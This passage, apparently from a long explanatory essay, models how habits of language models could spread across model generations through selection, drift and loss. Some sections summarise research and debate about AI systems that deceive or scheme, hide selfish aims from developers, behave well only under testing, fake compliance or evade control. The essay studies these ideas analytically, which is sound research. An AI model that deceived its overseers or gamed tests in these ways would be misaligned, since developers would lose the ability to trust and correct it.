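The habit doesn't appear in the formula for fitness, but it spreads as long as it occurs more often with the method than without it. Here *w*₀ is 0, *b* is 1 and Cov(*m*, *x*) is 0.15. Dividing *b* Cov(*m*, *x*) by the average fitness of 0.5 gives the rise of 30 percentage points.

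In animals and plants, sexual reproduction gradually separates traits that began together. Developers can separate them in one step by copying the training method without the examples that teach the habit. But they have to know which part of the method produces which trait, and they can't separate traits as cleanly in an existing set of weights. Hitchhiking should therefore last longest where developers keep training old weights or reuse a method they only partly understand.

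A habit that spreads this way can still change the web. A1's worked solutions might even improve every later model's maths, but that benefit would not be why the habit spread.

### The dispute over competition between AI systems

Most of the published debate is about more alarming traits than showing the steps. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions. He predicts that companies and armed forces that hand more decisions to effective AI agents will beat those that don't. He expects the winning agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, because natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour. In an appendix, he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because both satisfy the conditions.

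Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions hold but argue that this difference decides which traits result. Selfishness is the usual product of blind selection, in which no intelligent agent controls who reproduces. Under domestication, people control reproduction, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by refusing to breed from aggressive ones. AI systems are still domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. They add that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army could choose the most lethal AI system.

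Hendrycks's best reply is that nobody controls the competition as a whole. Each company might prefer a cautious model and still release a riskier one for fear of losing customers. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation became safer under fierce competition because passengers and regulators demanded it. They concede that AI has far more uses than aircraft and that engineers understand it less well. They argue that breeders controlled their animals without knowing anything about DNA, but also mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Control over reproduction evidently doesn't prevent every unwanted side effect. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) likewise notes that dogs still bite after thousands of years of breeding.

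An AI system might also understand what its developers select for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich call this argument close to circular, because a system that hides selfish aims must already have them. For natural selection to produce those aims, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and responding. Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect that.

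Their answer works less well for habits such as showing the steps. Developers have a reason to look for aggression and remove it, but a harmless-looking habit can go unnoticed even if nothing conceals it. The paper's stronger argument against selection for such habits is that when companies copy one another's methods, lineages mix, and the differences between them have less influence on later models.

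Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), compares this to the difference between domesticated and feral animals, and thinks they overstate how close AI is to being feral. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying affordable protection against serious harm. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful but say regulators can't apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

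Commercial language models fit neither category completely. Developers choose which models have successors, as breeders do, but they don't control which of a model's answers people repost. The reposted text spreads in something like an ecosystem, and developers see its effects as part of a test score.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) makes a similar distinction. In its mathematical model, an AI lineage gives up some growth when it helps people. If the benefits reach every lineage equally, selection favours the lineages that don't help. Helping can spread only if people direct their support to the lineages that helped, for instance by restoring them first after a failure. The private share is based on the same reasoning.

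### Patterns that cause their own selection

The behavioural selection model applies this kind of reasoning inside a single AI system. It concerns cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the system does, such as a tendency to write out each line of a sum. Training strengthens patterns whose actions earn reward and weakens others. To predict which patterns will shape a released system, researchers draw a diagram of causes and effects, then ask how much the actions a pattern leads to would increase that pattern's own influence after release.

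Very different patterns can do equally well in training. Suppose a coding assistant earns reward by passing tests. A fitness-seeker pursues the reward itself, or its own continued influence. A schemer pursues a later goal, such as long-term power, and earns reward to get deployed. A kludge is a collection of narrow habits that happen to suit the training tasks. All three can produce the same code during training and behave differently afterwards. A1's habit of showing its steps would be part of a kludge, since it requires no plan and no knowledge of how developers choose models.

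In the model, developers also test a system after training, and if they dislike the results, they change the training and try again. One such test offers the system a high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker accepts, which exposes it, so it does worse once the model includes testing. But developers who keep adjusting the training until a system passes may end up with one that behaves well only in tests.

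The diagram could be extended to later generations. A1's answers would affect web text, the web text would affect A2's score, and the score would affect the developer's decision to keep the recipe. The habit would then help cause its own persistence. This extension is a conjecture, and it fails if any of these effects is absent.

The main objection to the behavioural selection model is that the fittest pattern may never arise. Proponents of the selection model accept that many current AI models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some tricks that would have earned more reward. What a model learned in pretraining and the order in which it learns things afterwards can matter more than fitness, and future systems may also change their aims by reflecting on them. These doubts are stronger when traits are selected through their effect on web data, because developers see a successor's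 results only once per generation, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts a model many times in one run.

### A simulation of beliefs under alignment tests

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, follows populations of simple simulated models that hold beliefs. Each belief has a value *v*, which stands for its real effect on the world, and a signal *a*, which stands for its effect on an alignment test. Only the test score determines which models reproduce. The chance that model *i* becomes a parent is proportional to

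e^(β*F*ᵢ),

where *F*ᵢ is its score and β is the strength of selection. If two models' scores differ by 0.1, the better one is about 1.1 times as likely to reproduce when β is 1, and about 4.5 times as likely when β is 15.

Eicher counts a belief as deceptive if it does harm but looks good on the test, whether or not anything intends to deceive. In the simplest version, the share of such beliefs at the start is

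1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π,

where ρ is the correlation between value and signal. The share is 25% when ρ is 0 and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. Over 50 runs per setting, the final share averaged 34.7% when ρ was 0 and fell to zero when ρ was 1. The strength of selection made little difference, with final shares between 19% and 21% for every β tested.

The set-up largely determines these results. When ρ is 0, the test carries no information about value, so half of the beliefs that look good are harmful. Selection that removes beliefs that look bad must therefore push the share of deceptive beliefs from 25% towards 50%. Harm reduces a model's chance of reproducing only if the test detects it.

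A second version draws beliefs from three clusters. The benign and deceptive clusters have the same average signal, 0.7, while neutral beliefs average 0.2. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, the final deceptive share was 31.8%, which Eicher calls troubling. But the final share also counts neutral beliefs with a slightly negative value and a positive signal as deceptive, so it isn't directly comparable with the 10%. If each cluster had a spread of 0.5 in both value and signal, and the other two clusters were equally common, the deceptive share would be about 24% at the start.

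Later versions add mutation, which replaces some inherited beliefs with random ones. When β was 15, the average test score rose from 0.70 to 0.96. The average true value stayed slightly negative, at −0.058 under weak selection and −0.083 under strong selection. Eicher also let each test question respond to similar beliefs together, and suggests that beliefs with poor signals then spread by hitchhiking on beliefs with good ones. The paper reports scores, values and deceptive shares but doesn't count the hitchhikers separately, so this remains an interpretation.

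Finally, Eicher let the tests change. Aiming new questions at common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.060. Better evaluators, represented by a rising ρ, cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both changes with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, with no clear change in scores. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so the results don't show which combination mattered.

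The simulation shows how a habit can survive tests that measure the wrong thing. Its models copy beliefs directly from their parents and never write text that is used to train other models, so it doesn't test traits that shape training data.

### When people control only the computing power

Developers have less control if AI systems design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) represents possible designs as an endless branching tree. Each program determines how likely it is to propose each possible successor. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this amount is the program's fitness.

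Long-run success then depends on a lineage's growth over many generations, which Harris calls its lineage exponent:

g = lim (*f*₀ × *f*₁ × … × *f*ₛ₋₁)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows,

where each *f* is the average fitness of the lineage's members in one generation. Suppose lineage A's average alternates between 1.0 and 1.3, while B's is always 1.1. B is ahead after one generation, but after two generations A has grown by a factor of 1.3 and B by only 1.21. If the pattern continues, A's descendants eventually make up nearly the whole population.

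A habit that is harmful at first and beneficial later could spread in this way, but only if people keep supplying the lineage with computing power in the meantime. If they stop after A's first disappointing result, its fitness becomes zero and the benefit never arrives.

Harris also shows that fitness need not rise, since a program may design worse successors. Fitness converges on the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has some minimum chance of producing a line of locked copies of itself. If deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness, selection favours both deception and real ability. Harris therefore suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks instead of human judgement. That might reduce the reward for deception, but it would not stop A1's worked solutions from raising A2's score on an objective maths test.

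The theory leaves out communication between AIs, so it can't describe a public web that several lineages write and read. But Harris notes that the formulas for a lineage's growth don't apply to traits in general, because a trait can also appear in lineages that previously lacked it. Worked solutions on the web could spread a trait this way when B2 imitates A1.

### Four explanations and how to separate them

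Suppose lineages that show their steps are replacing lineages that don't. Developers may want the habit, or a reward may favour it directly, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. The habit may also spread because it accompanies another trait that selection favours, or because of its effect on training data. These explanations imply different outcomes for A2 if nobody can train on A1's text.

| Explanation | Without A1's text | What would stop the spread |
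|---|---|---|
| Deliberate choice | Engineers still teach the habit and prefer models that have it | A different decision about style |
| Direct reward | The reward still favours the habit | A neutral reward or test |
| Hitchhiking | A2 keeps its lead, which has another source | Separating the habit from the favoured trait |
| Benefit through changed data | A2's lead over B2 shrinks or disappears | Removing the text or giving rivals the same benefit |

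The test measures A2's lead rather than how often it shows its steps, because without A1's text A2 might do this less often under any of the explanations, having fewer examples to imitate. Researchers could avoid this problem by using post-training to make A2 show its steps equally often in every comparison.

A developer with access to both recipes could separate the explanations in four steps:

1. **Search the records.** Instructions to raters, design documents and release decisions from before the spread may show that somebody asked for the habit. Explanations written afterwards are weaker evidence.
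2. **Score matched answers.** Researchers take pairs of answers with the same result, one with steps and one without, and run them through the reward signals and benchmarks. A consistent preference for the steps suggests direct reward.
3. **Remove the habit from A2.** Researchers train A2 again with the same recipe and data, but teach it to give bare results. If its score and its users' ratings fall, the habit has an immediate benefit. If they don't, hitchhiking and changed data remain possible, because A2's own answers can't affect the crawl it trained on.
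4. **Remove A1's text.** Researchers train A2 and B2 with and without A1's worked solutions, replacing them with the same amount of other text.

Suppose A2 scores 74 and B2 scores 73 when both train on A1's text, but A2 scores 70 and B2 scores 71 when neither does. Training on the text moves A2 from one point behind B2 to one point ahead, so the text could be why developers keep recipe A. If A2 led by one point in both cases, the text would not be why they keep it, even if it raised both scores.

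The fourth step is the hardest and would need the same pre-2022 crawl and repeated runs as the experiment described earlier.

Several explanations can be true at once. Users may like worked solutions, which gives A1 an immediate advantage, and the same solutions may later help A2 more than B2. Researchers would then need to estimate how much each effect influenced the developer's choice.

### How developers remove traits

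Even a habit with an advantage can disappear if developers remove it often enough. The loss rate, *u*, is the chance that a lineage loses a trait in one generation. If audits, data filters and redesign remove it independently, with chances *a*, *f* and *d*, then

*u* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)(1 − *d*).

If a trait faces three independent chances of being lost in each generation, of 10%, 20% and 30%, about half of lineages would lose it per generation and only about 13% would keep it for three generations. These figures are invented, and the real chances could be linked. For example, an audit that finds a habit may prompt engineers to change both the filter and the recipe.

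Audits raise the loss rate when researchers notice a habit, find its source and remove it. Researchers are most likely to find habits that someone thought to look for, or that differ clearly from earlier models. They can easily miss a habit that every model shares, because comparing models won't reveal it. They are also unlikely to remove a habit that users enjoy, and auditors would probably count showing the steps as a strength.

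Data filters work on the text instead of the model. They can delete repeated phrases, banned words and copied test questions, but they may keep a worked solution in varied wording because it looks like good teaching material. Keyword filters also miss hidden traits that are passed between closely related models through unrelated text. A filter trained on an older model's grades may even slow the loss of traits by favouring the kind of text that model graded highly.

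Redesigning a model can remove habits that nobody has identified, because new weights and new post-training examples don't automatically preserve them. It is less effective against habits that come from parts the developer keeps. For example, a new model can have a different architecture and still learn its predecessor's style from a reused reward signal.

Removal can also favour the forms of a trait that are hardest to find. Suppose a habit has an obvious form, which audits remove from 80% of lineages per generation, and a subtle form, which they remove from 10%. If the two start equally common, the subtle form makes up about 82% of the remaining cases after one generation and 95% after two. Boudry makes a similar point in Quillette about bacteria that survive antibiotics and reproduce.

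Stricter penalties don't necessarily solve this problem. Lo and Zhao find that when evaluation is imperfect, penalties must be strong enough to discourage unwanted behaviour but not so strong that faking compliance or evading control becomes the better strategy. They also find that good behaviour established through restrictions can fade after the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding it. Similarly, a developer that filters out a habit but leaves its cause in the training recipe may see the habit return when the filter changes.

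## How strong the selection could be, compared with the replicator equation

A habit such as showing the steps can spread by selection only if its advantage outweighs *u*, the rate at which lineages lose it. With the invented inputs below, the advantage is about 3% per generation. Even if no lineage lost the habit, it would take about 149 generations to spread from 10% to 90% of lineages. The model lines with the clearest public records have had only three or four generations since 2022.

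### Three equations for selection

The replicator equation describes how a type's share of the population changes when types differ in fitness:

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(*f* − f̄),

where *p* is the type's share, *f* is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness of the population. Suppose 30% of lineages show their steps and have a fitness of 1.03, while the others have a fitness of 1. The average is 1.009, so the share rises by about 0.3 × 0.021, or 0.6 percentage points per generation. A benefit that all lineages share raises *f* and f̄ equally and cancels out. The equation assumes that successors always have their parent's type and that no new types appear, so a habit that dies out can't return.

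For traits that vary by degree, such as an animal's weight, breeders use the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*²*S*.

The selection differential, *S*, is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and that of the whole population. The heritability, *h*², is the fraction of that gap that reaches the next generation, as *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* explains. The part that reaches the next generation is the response to selection, *R*. For language models, *h*² corresponds to the slope that relates successors to their parents.

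*R* is the difference between a selected population and a similar unselected one. In *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching*, a ten-generation experiment on plants, researchers compared each selected population with a control population in the same generation. Without the control, a change that affected every plant could have looked like a response to selection. Strictly, the equation applies only within a single population, according to *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes*. Lineages from companies with different budgets, raters and private data may not behave like a single population.

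The Price equation also includes changes within lineages. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls its covariance the selection term and the rest the transmission term. Suppose the lineages in the example also have a 10% chance of losing the habit in each generation. Selection raises the habit's share by 0.6 percentage points and losses lower it by 3.1, so it falls from 30% to 27.6%. Without selection, it would fall to 27%. The breeder's equation therefore gives a positive response of 0.6 points even though the habit becomes rarer.

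*The Price Equation Program* shows that when copying is perfect, only the covariance term of the Price equation remains. The result then agrees with the replicator equation. But the Price equation also works for learning and culture, where copies are often inaccurate. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies it to language change.

Harris applies the equation to fitness itself. With perfect copying, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. In the example, the increase is only about 0.0002 because the lineages differ so little in fitness.

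Gardner stresses that the Price equation is true by definition and only divides a change into its parts. Its critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Predicting what language models will do therefore requires estimates of the advantage and the loss rate from other sources.

### Which assumptions fail

Dalla Riva sets other conditions, besides the stable fitness mentioned earlier, for model lineages to follow a replicator equation with mutation. Each model must stay fixed while in use, and developers must choose parents in proportion to fitness. Successors must inherit the trait unless a mutation changes it, and the next generation must depend only on the present one.

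Commercial development departs from these conditions in several ways. The simple equation ignores chance, which is reasonable for thousands of lineages but not for ten. Successors often differ from their parents because engineers change the recipe. Fitness changes when developers adopt new benchmarks or rivals publish similar text. The benefit of A1's worked solutions also comes a generation later, so A2's fitness depends partly on a model its developer may already have retired.

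Dalla Riva treats deliberate engineering and borrowing between laboratories as harmless departures if they serve the same goal as selection, because they then bring the population to the same result sooner. This makes sense for a trait that improves a model's own performance, but A1's habit has an advantage only while lineages differ. If B's developer copies the habit or obtains the same text, the advantage shrinks or disappears, even though both models may have improved.

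### A model with selection and loss

A simple model can include both selection and imperfect copying. Let *p* be the share of lineages with the habit, *s* their relative advantage per generation (the selection coefficient) and *u* the loss rate. The share in the next generation is

*p*′ = (1 − *u*) · *p*(1 + *s*) / (1 + *ps*).

The fraction is the habit's share after selection, and 1 − *u* is the proportion of those lineages that keep it. When the habit is rare, *ps* is close to zero and the share is multiplied by (1 − *u*)(1 + *s*) in each generation. A rare habit therefore spreads only if

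(1 − *u*)(1 + *s*) > 1.

If it does spread, its share settles at

*p*\* = 1 − *u*(1 + *s*)/*s*.

A reliable habit with a small advantage can do better than an unreliable one with a large advantage. With *s* at 0.10 and *u* at 0.10, a rare habit shrinks by 1% per generation. With *s* at 0.03 and *u* at 0.01, it grows by 2%. Harris describes a similar effect in biology called survival of the flattest. Organisms on a high but narrow fitness peak can lose to those on a lower, broader one, because mutation quickly carries their descendants off the peak. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

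The formula also holds with a one-generation delay if *p* stands for the share of lineages whose previous model had the habit. All of these lineages get the advantage, including those that have since lost the habit, and the habit is present in a fraction (1 − *u*)*p* of lineages. The delay mainly hinders a new habit, which has no advantage in its first generation.

### The advantage of showing the steps

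For small effects, the selection coefficient is roughly

*s* ≈ *i* × *b* × *k*.

The values in the table are all invented.

| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *i*, selection intensity | How far the average score of the lineages that developers keep lies above the overall average, in standard deviations | 1.4 |
| *b*, data benefit | How much a model's text raises its successor's score, in standard deviations | 0.1 |
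| *k*, private share | The part of that benefit that its own lineage gets over and above what rivals get | 0.2 |

Suppose maths scores have a standard deviation of 10 points between lineages. A1's worked solutions then raise A2's score by 1 point and its rivals' scores by 0.8, which gives A2 a lead of 0.2 points.

The selection intensity depends on how many lineages developers keep. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* gives the formula

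*i* = *z*/α,

where α is the share kept and *z* is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff. If developers keep the top fifth, the cutoff is 0.84 standard deviations above the average and *z* is 0.28, so *i* is 1.4.

A small lead of *bk* raises a lineage's chance of passing the cutoff by about *z* × *bk*. Other lineages pass with a chance of α, so the relative advantage *s* is *zbk*/α, or *ibk*. With the values in the table, *s* is 0.028.

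*Optimization of family sizes in sets of crosses* points out that this formula overestimates selection when there are few candidates. On average, the best two of ten lineages score 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, which lowers *s* to about 0.025. If the cost of long answers lowers fitness by 0.01, the net advantage falls from 0.03 to about 0.02. If it lowers fitness by more than 0.03, selection acts against the habit.

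Without losses, it is easy to calculate how long the habit takes to spread. In each generation, the ratio of lineages with the habit to lineages without it is multiplied by 1 + *s*. *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* gives the equivalent solution for genes. Going from 10% to 90% raises this ratio from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase, which takes

ln 81 / ln 1.03 ≈ 149 generations.

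With the unrounded value of 0.028, it takes about 159.

Losses can stop a habit from spreading. With a loss rate *u* of 0.1, (1 − *u*)(1 + *s*) is 0.927, so a rare habit loses about 7% of its share per generation and eventually disappears. With a loss rate of 0.01, the habit settles at about 66% of lineages.

These figures assume that the advantage stays the same as the habit spreads. But once the web has plenty of worked solutions, those from one more lineage may add little. If the advantage falls from 0.03 towards zero in proportion to the share of lineages without the habit, then with a loss rate of 0.01 the habit settles near 42% instead of 66%.

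### Redesign and copying between developers

Engineers can change the share of lineages with a habit much faster than selection of this strength can. If one developer in ten decides to teach its model to show the steps, the share rises from 30% to 40% in a single generation. Selection with *s* at 0.03 would take about 15 generations to produce the same rise. A decision to remove the habit can lower the share just as quickly.

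Copying between developers can also keep a habit going when selection can't. Let *m* be the chance that a lineage without the habit acquires it in a given generation, either from a rival's recipe or because its engineers add it. If *q* is the habit's share after selection, then

*p*′ = (1 − *u*)*q* + *m*(1 − *q*).

With *u* and *m* both at 0.1, the habit settles at 50% even if it has no advantage. An advantage of 0.03 raises this to 53%. We could therefore learn little about selection from a survey that found the habit in half of all lineages. Without copying from other lineages, the same loss rate would eliminate the habit. Harris's theory represents this copying with an immigration term.

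Training models on the same skills can also reduce the effect of selection. Gilestro tested this with three lineages of language models that learned the same six skills in different orders. After each generation, a copy of the highest-scoring lineage replaced the lowest-scoring one. Selection raised the average score early on, but the final scores were similar, probably because every lineage had learned all six skills by then. Lineages that never merged their weights with others ended at 0.804 with selection and 0.796 without it. The gap between commercial models could close in the same way if every developer adds similar maths data.

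### Chance in a small population

When there are few lineages, the share that have a habit can change a great deal by chance, which biologists call drift. Gilestro also studies drift, but mostly in the text samples used to train one model, whereas here chance affects which whole lineages continue. Gardner separates this kind of drift from selection by using expected fitness, the average number of successors a lineage would have over all possible outcomes.

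Suppose three of ten lineages show their steps, and each of the ten successors gets its parent by an independent draw. With no difference in fitness, the share would typically change in one generation by

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) = √(0.3 × 0.7/10) ≈ 0.14,

where *N* is the number of lineages. Selection with *s* at 0.03 changes it by about 0.006, so the effect of chance is more than 20 times as large.

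Even this underestimates the effect of chance if developers keep only the top fifth of lineages. Ten lineages would then leave two parents, and picking two at random typically changes the share by about 0.31. Stronger selection raises *i* but leaves fewer parents, which makes the outcome more random.

If the ten independent draws continue for many generations without losses or copying, a habit that starts in three lineages and has no advantage has a 30% chance of spreading to all ten. An advantage of 0.03 raises that chance to about 37%. By chance alone, the habit either spreads to all ten lineages or disappears in about 12 generations on average, compared with the 149 that selection would need in a large population.

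A habit that begins in a single lineage faces worse odds. In a large population, its chance of spreading is

1 − e^(−2*s*) ≈ 2*s*,

or about 6% when *s* is 0.03. *Evolutionary rescue in resistance to pesticides* notes that this formula is accurate only for weak selection and counts anything above 0.1 as strong. In a population of ten, a single lineage has a 10% chance of taking over by luck, and the advantage raises it to about 13%.

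Selection can be much stronger in animal breeding. Johansson, Pettersson and colleagues (2010), in *Genome-Wide Effects of Long-Term Divergent Selection*, studied two lines of chickens that breeders had selected for high or low body weight over 50 generations. By the end, the lines' average weights differed ninefold. They estimated selection coefficients of 0.19 to 0.93 for stretches of DNA with a known effect on weight. Based on the number of parents, each line had an effective population size of about 35 birds.

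Selection outweighs drift when population size times *s* is greater than 1. For the weakest of those chicken genes, the product was 6.6. For ten model lineages with *s* at 0.03, the product is 0.3. In simulations with a selection coefficient about half that of the weakest gene, the favoured variant had completely taken over in only 45% of runs after 40 generations. Johansson and colleagues estimate that, in the real chickens, selection explains 50% to 70% of the places in the genome where the two lines became fixed for different variants, leaving the rest to chance.

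### Pretraining generations since 2022

Counting releases would overstate the number of generations. Meta's papers and announcements describe four rounds of pretraining, for Llama 1 and Llama 2 in 2023, Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025. The Allen Institute for AI has documented three, for OLMo and OLMo 2 in 2024 and Olmo 3 in 2025. These counts treat the different sizes of each model as one generation.

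OpenAI publishes less about its base models. The Next Web reported that GPT-5.5 was the first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5. If that is right, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are three generations. GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained on text, images and sound together, is probably another.

Four generations include only three steps, which would raise the habit's share from 30% to about 32% if *s* were 0.03 and there were no losses. With ten lineages, chance would typically move the share by about 24 percentage points over the same period. Selection probably had even less effect in the earliest step, because the web contained almost no machine-written text before 2022. Historical records therefore can't show whether selection of this strength exists. At one generation a year, the share would take about 150 years to go from 10% to 90%.

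### When selection would matter

Developers may select much less strictly than the example assumes. *Genetic Evaluation of Hip Score in UK Labrador Retrievers* shows how to estimate selection intensity from actual progress:

*i* = Δ*G* × *L* / (*h*²σ),

where Δ*G* is the yearly improvement, *L* is the length of a generation in years and σ is the standard deviation of the trait. Progress against hip dysplasia, a malformation of the hip joint, implied an intensity of only 0.27. Breeders would have achieved the same by breeding from the best 85% of dogs. Model developers may also keep most of their lineages and drop only the worst.

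The table shows how the result changes with different inputs. Inputs not listed for a case keep their earlier values. The last column gives the number of lineages at which population size times *s* reaches 1, assuming chance works as it does in the ten independent draws.

| Case | *s* | Generations from 10% to 90% without losses | Loss rate that cancels the advantage | Lineages needed to outweigh chance |
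|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.03 | 149 | 2.9% | 33 |
| Habit costs 0.01 in fitness | 0.02 | 222 | 2.0% | 50 |
| Intensity as low as for Labradors | 0.005 | 816 | 0.5% | 185 |
| Whole benefit private (*k* = 1) | 0.14 | 34 | 12% | 7 |
| *k* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 | about 0.8 | 6 or 7 | 45% | 2 |

The short formula overstates or understates large effects, so the last row comes from the bell curve directly.

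Keeping the whole benefit private makes selection five times stronger, but the habit's spread still depends on how often lineages lose it. With *k* at 1, the habit settles at only 19% of lineages if the loss rate is 0.1, and near 92% if it is 0.01. Selection would matter within a few generations only if model-written text greatly improved successors, rivals couldn't use that text, and developers seldom removed the habit.

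Automated recipe search could make selection matter sooner by completing many rounds quickly. Suppose that a program tests 100 recipes a day on small models and keeps the best 20, and that each model writes text that only its own successors train on, so *k* is 1. If *b* is 0.1, then *s* is 0.14, and a habit could go from 10% to 90% of recipes in 34 days. Even if chance has as much effect as it would in a population of 20, selection should outweigh it, because population size times *s* is 2.8.

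An ordinary search, in which every recipe draws on the same stored crawl, would not have this effect however fast it runs.

Dalla Riva's Lisp experiment gives a rough idea of how fast such a search works. If the average share of bracketed code behaved like the share of lineages with a habit, its rise over 25 generations would correspond to an *s* of about 0.09, three times the value in the example. The comparison is loose because each recipe can have any share of bracketed code from 0 to 1, and because bracketed code improved the scores of models in the same generation.

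### Which inputs researchers have measured

No commercial lineage has published values for all the inputs, and most of the evidence comes from small experiments:

- Nobody appears to have estimated the selection intensity between commercial lineages. Tests of many variants on Chatbot Arena don't supply it, because those variants share the same past text.
- The data benefit remains a guess, because nobody appears to have run the experiment with and without one commercial model's text.
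- For the private share, the closest figures come from the small models of Vu and colleagues, where it was zero or negative.
- The best laboratory figure for losses comes from *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, where the number of answers that showed the trait fell by about 10% per round. This measures fading within a lineage, so it is only a rough guide to the chance that a commercial lineage loses a habit entirely.

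The number of competing lineages is easier to find, for example from Chatbot Arena's list of providers, but some lineages share base models or data and so may not be independent.

### Estimating the private share

Researchers could estimate *k* with the four-model comparison described earlier, which measures how many points A1's text adds with A's recipe and with B's. A's recipe would have to include any private logs or filters its developer would use in practice, and B's recipe only what a rival could obtain. If both teams had the same data, the comparison would miss the main source of a private benefit.

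The difference between the two gains is much harder to measure than either score. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation σ, and the difference between the gains is δ, each of the four combinations needs about

*n* ≈ 31(σ/δ)²

runs, about twice as many as the earlier formula for a single gap gives. In the invented example, δ is 0.2 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that means about 3,100 runs for each combination. Even if the whole 1-point benefit were private, each combination would need about 125.

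A less noisy measure, such as how well the models predict correct solutions, would reduce the number of runs needed. Researchers could also increase the amount of A1's text, but *k* might then differ from its value in a real crawl. If the gains are small, their ratio becomes unstable, and it is better to report their difference. This difference divided by the standard deviation of scores between lineages equals *bk*, so estimating *s* doesn't require separate values of *b* and *k*.

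### Estimating the loss rate

To measure the loss rate, researchers would need records of parent models and their successors. They would define the habit in advance, for example as showing the steps in at least half of answers to a fixed set of maths questions, and give the same questions to each archived model and its successor. The loss rate is the number of successors that lost the habit divided by the number of parents that had it. If a developer ends a whole lineage, its end counts towards selection rather than the loss rate.

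A sharp cutoff can create false losses. If the cutoff is 50%, for example, a model that shows its steps in 52% of answers has the habit, and a successor that does so in 48% counts as having lost it, although the habit has barely changed. Researchers should therefore also report the rates and test each model on enough questions to measure them well. The slope relating successors to parents doesn't isolate losses either, because for a habit that a lineage either has or lacks, the slope is 1 − *u* − *m*, which combines losses with copying.

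The small number of generations limits how precisely the loss rate can be estimated. Ten lineages with the habit, each followed over three steps, provide 30 chances to lose it. If none did, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 10% per step. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 steps without a loss. Studying several habits at once would provide more data, but one redesign can remove many of them together, so the losses would not be independent.
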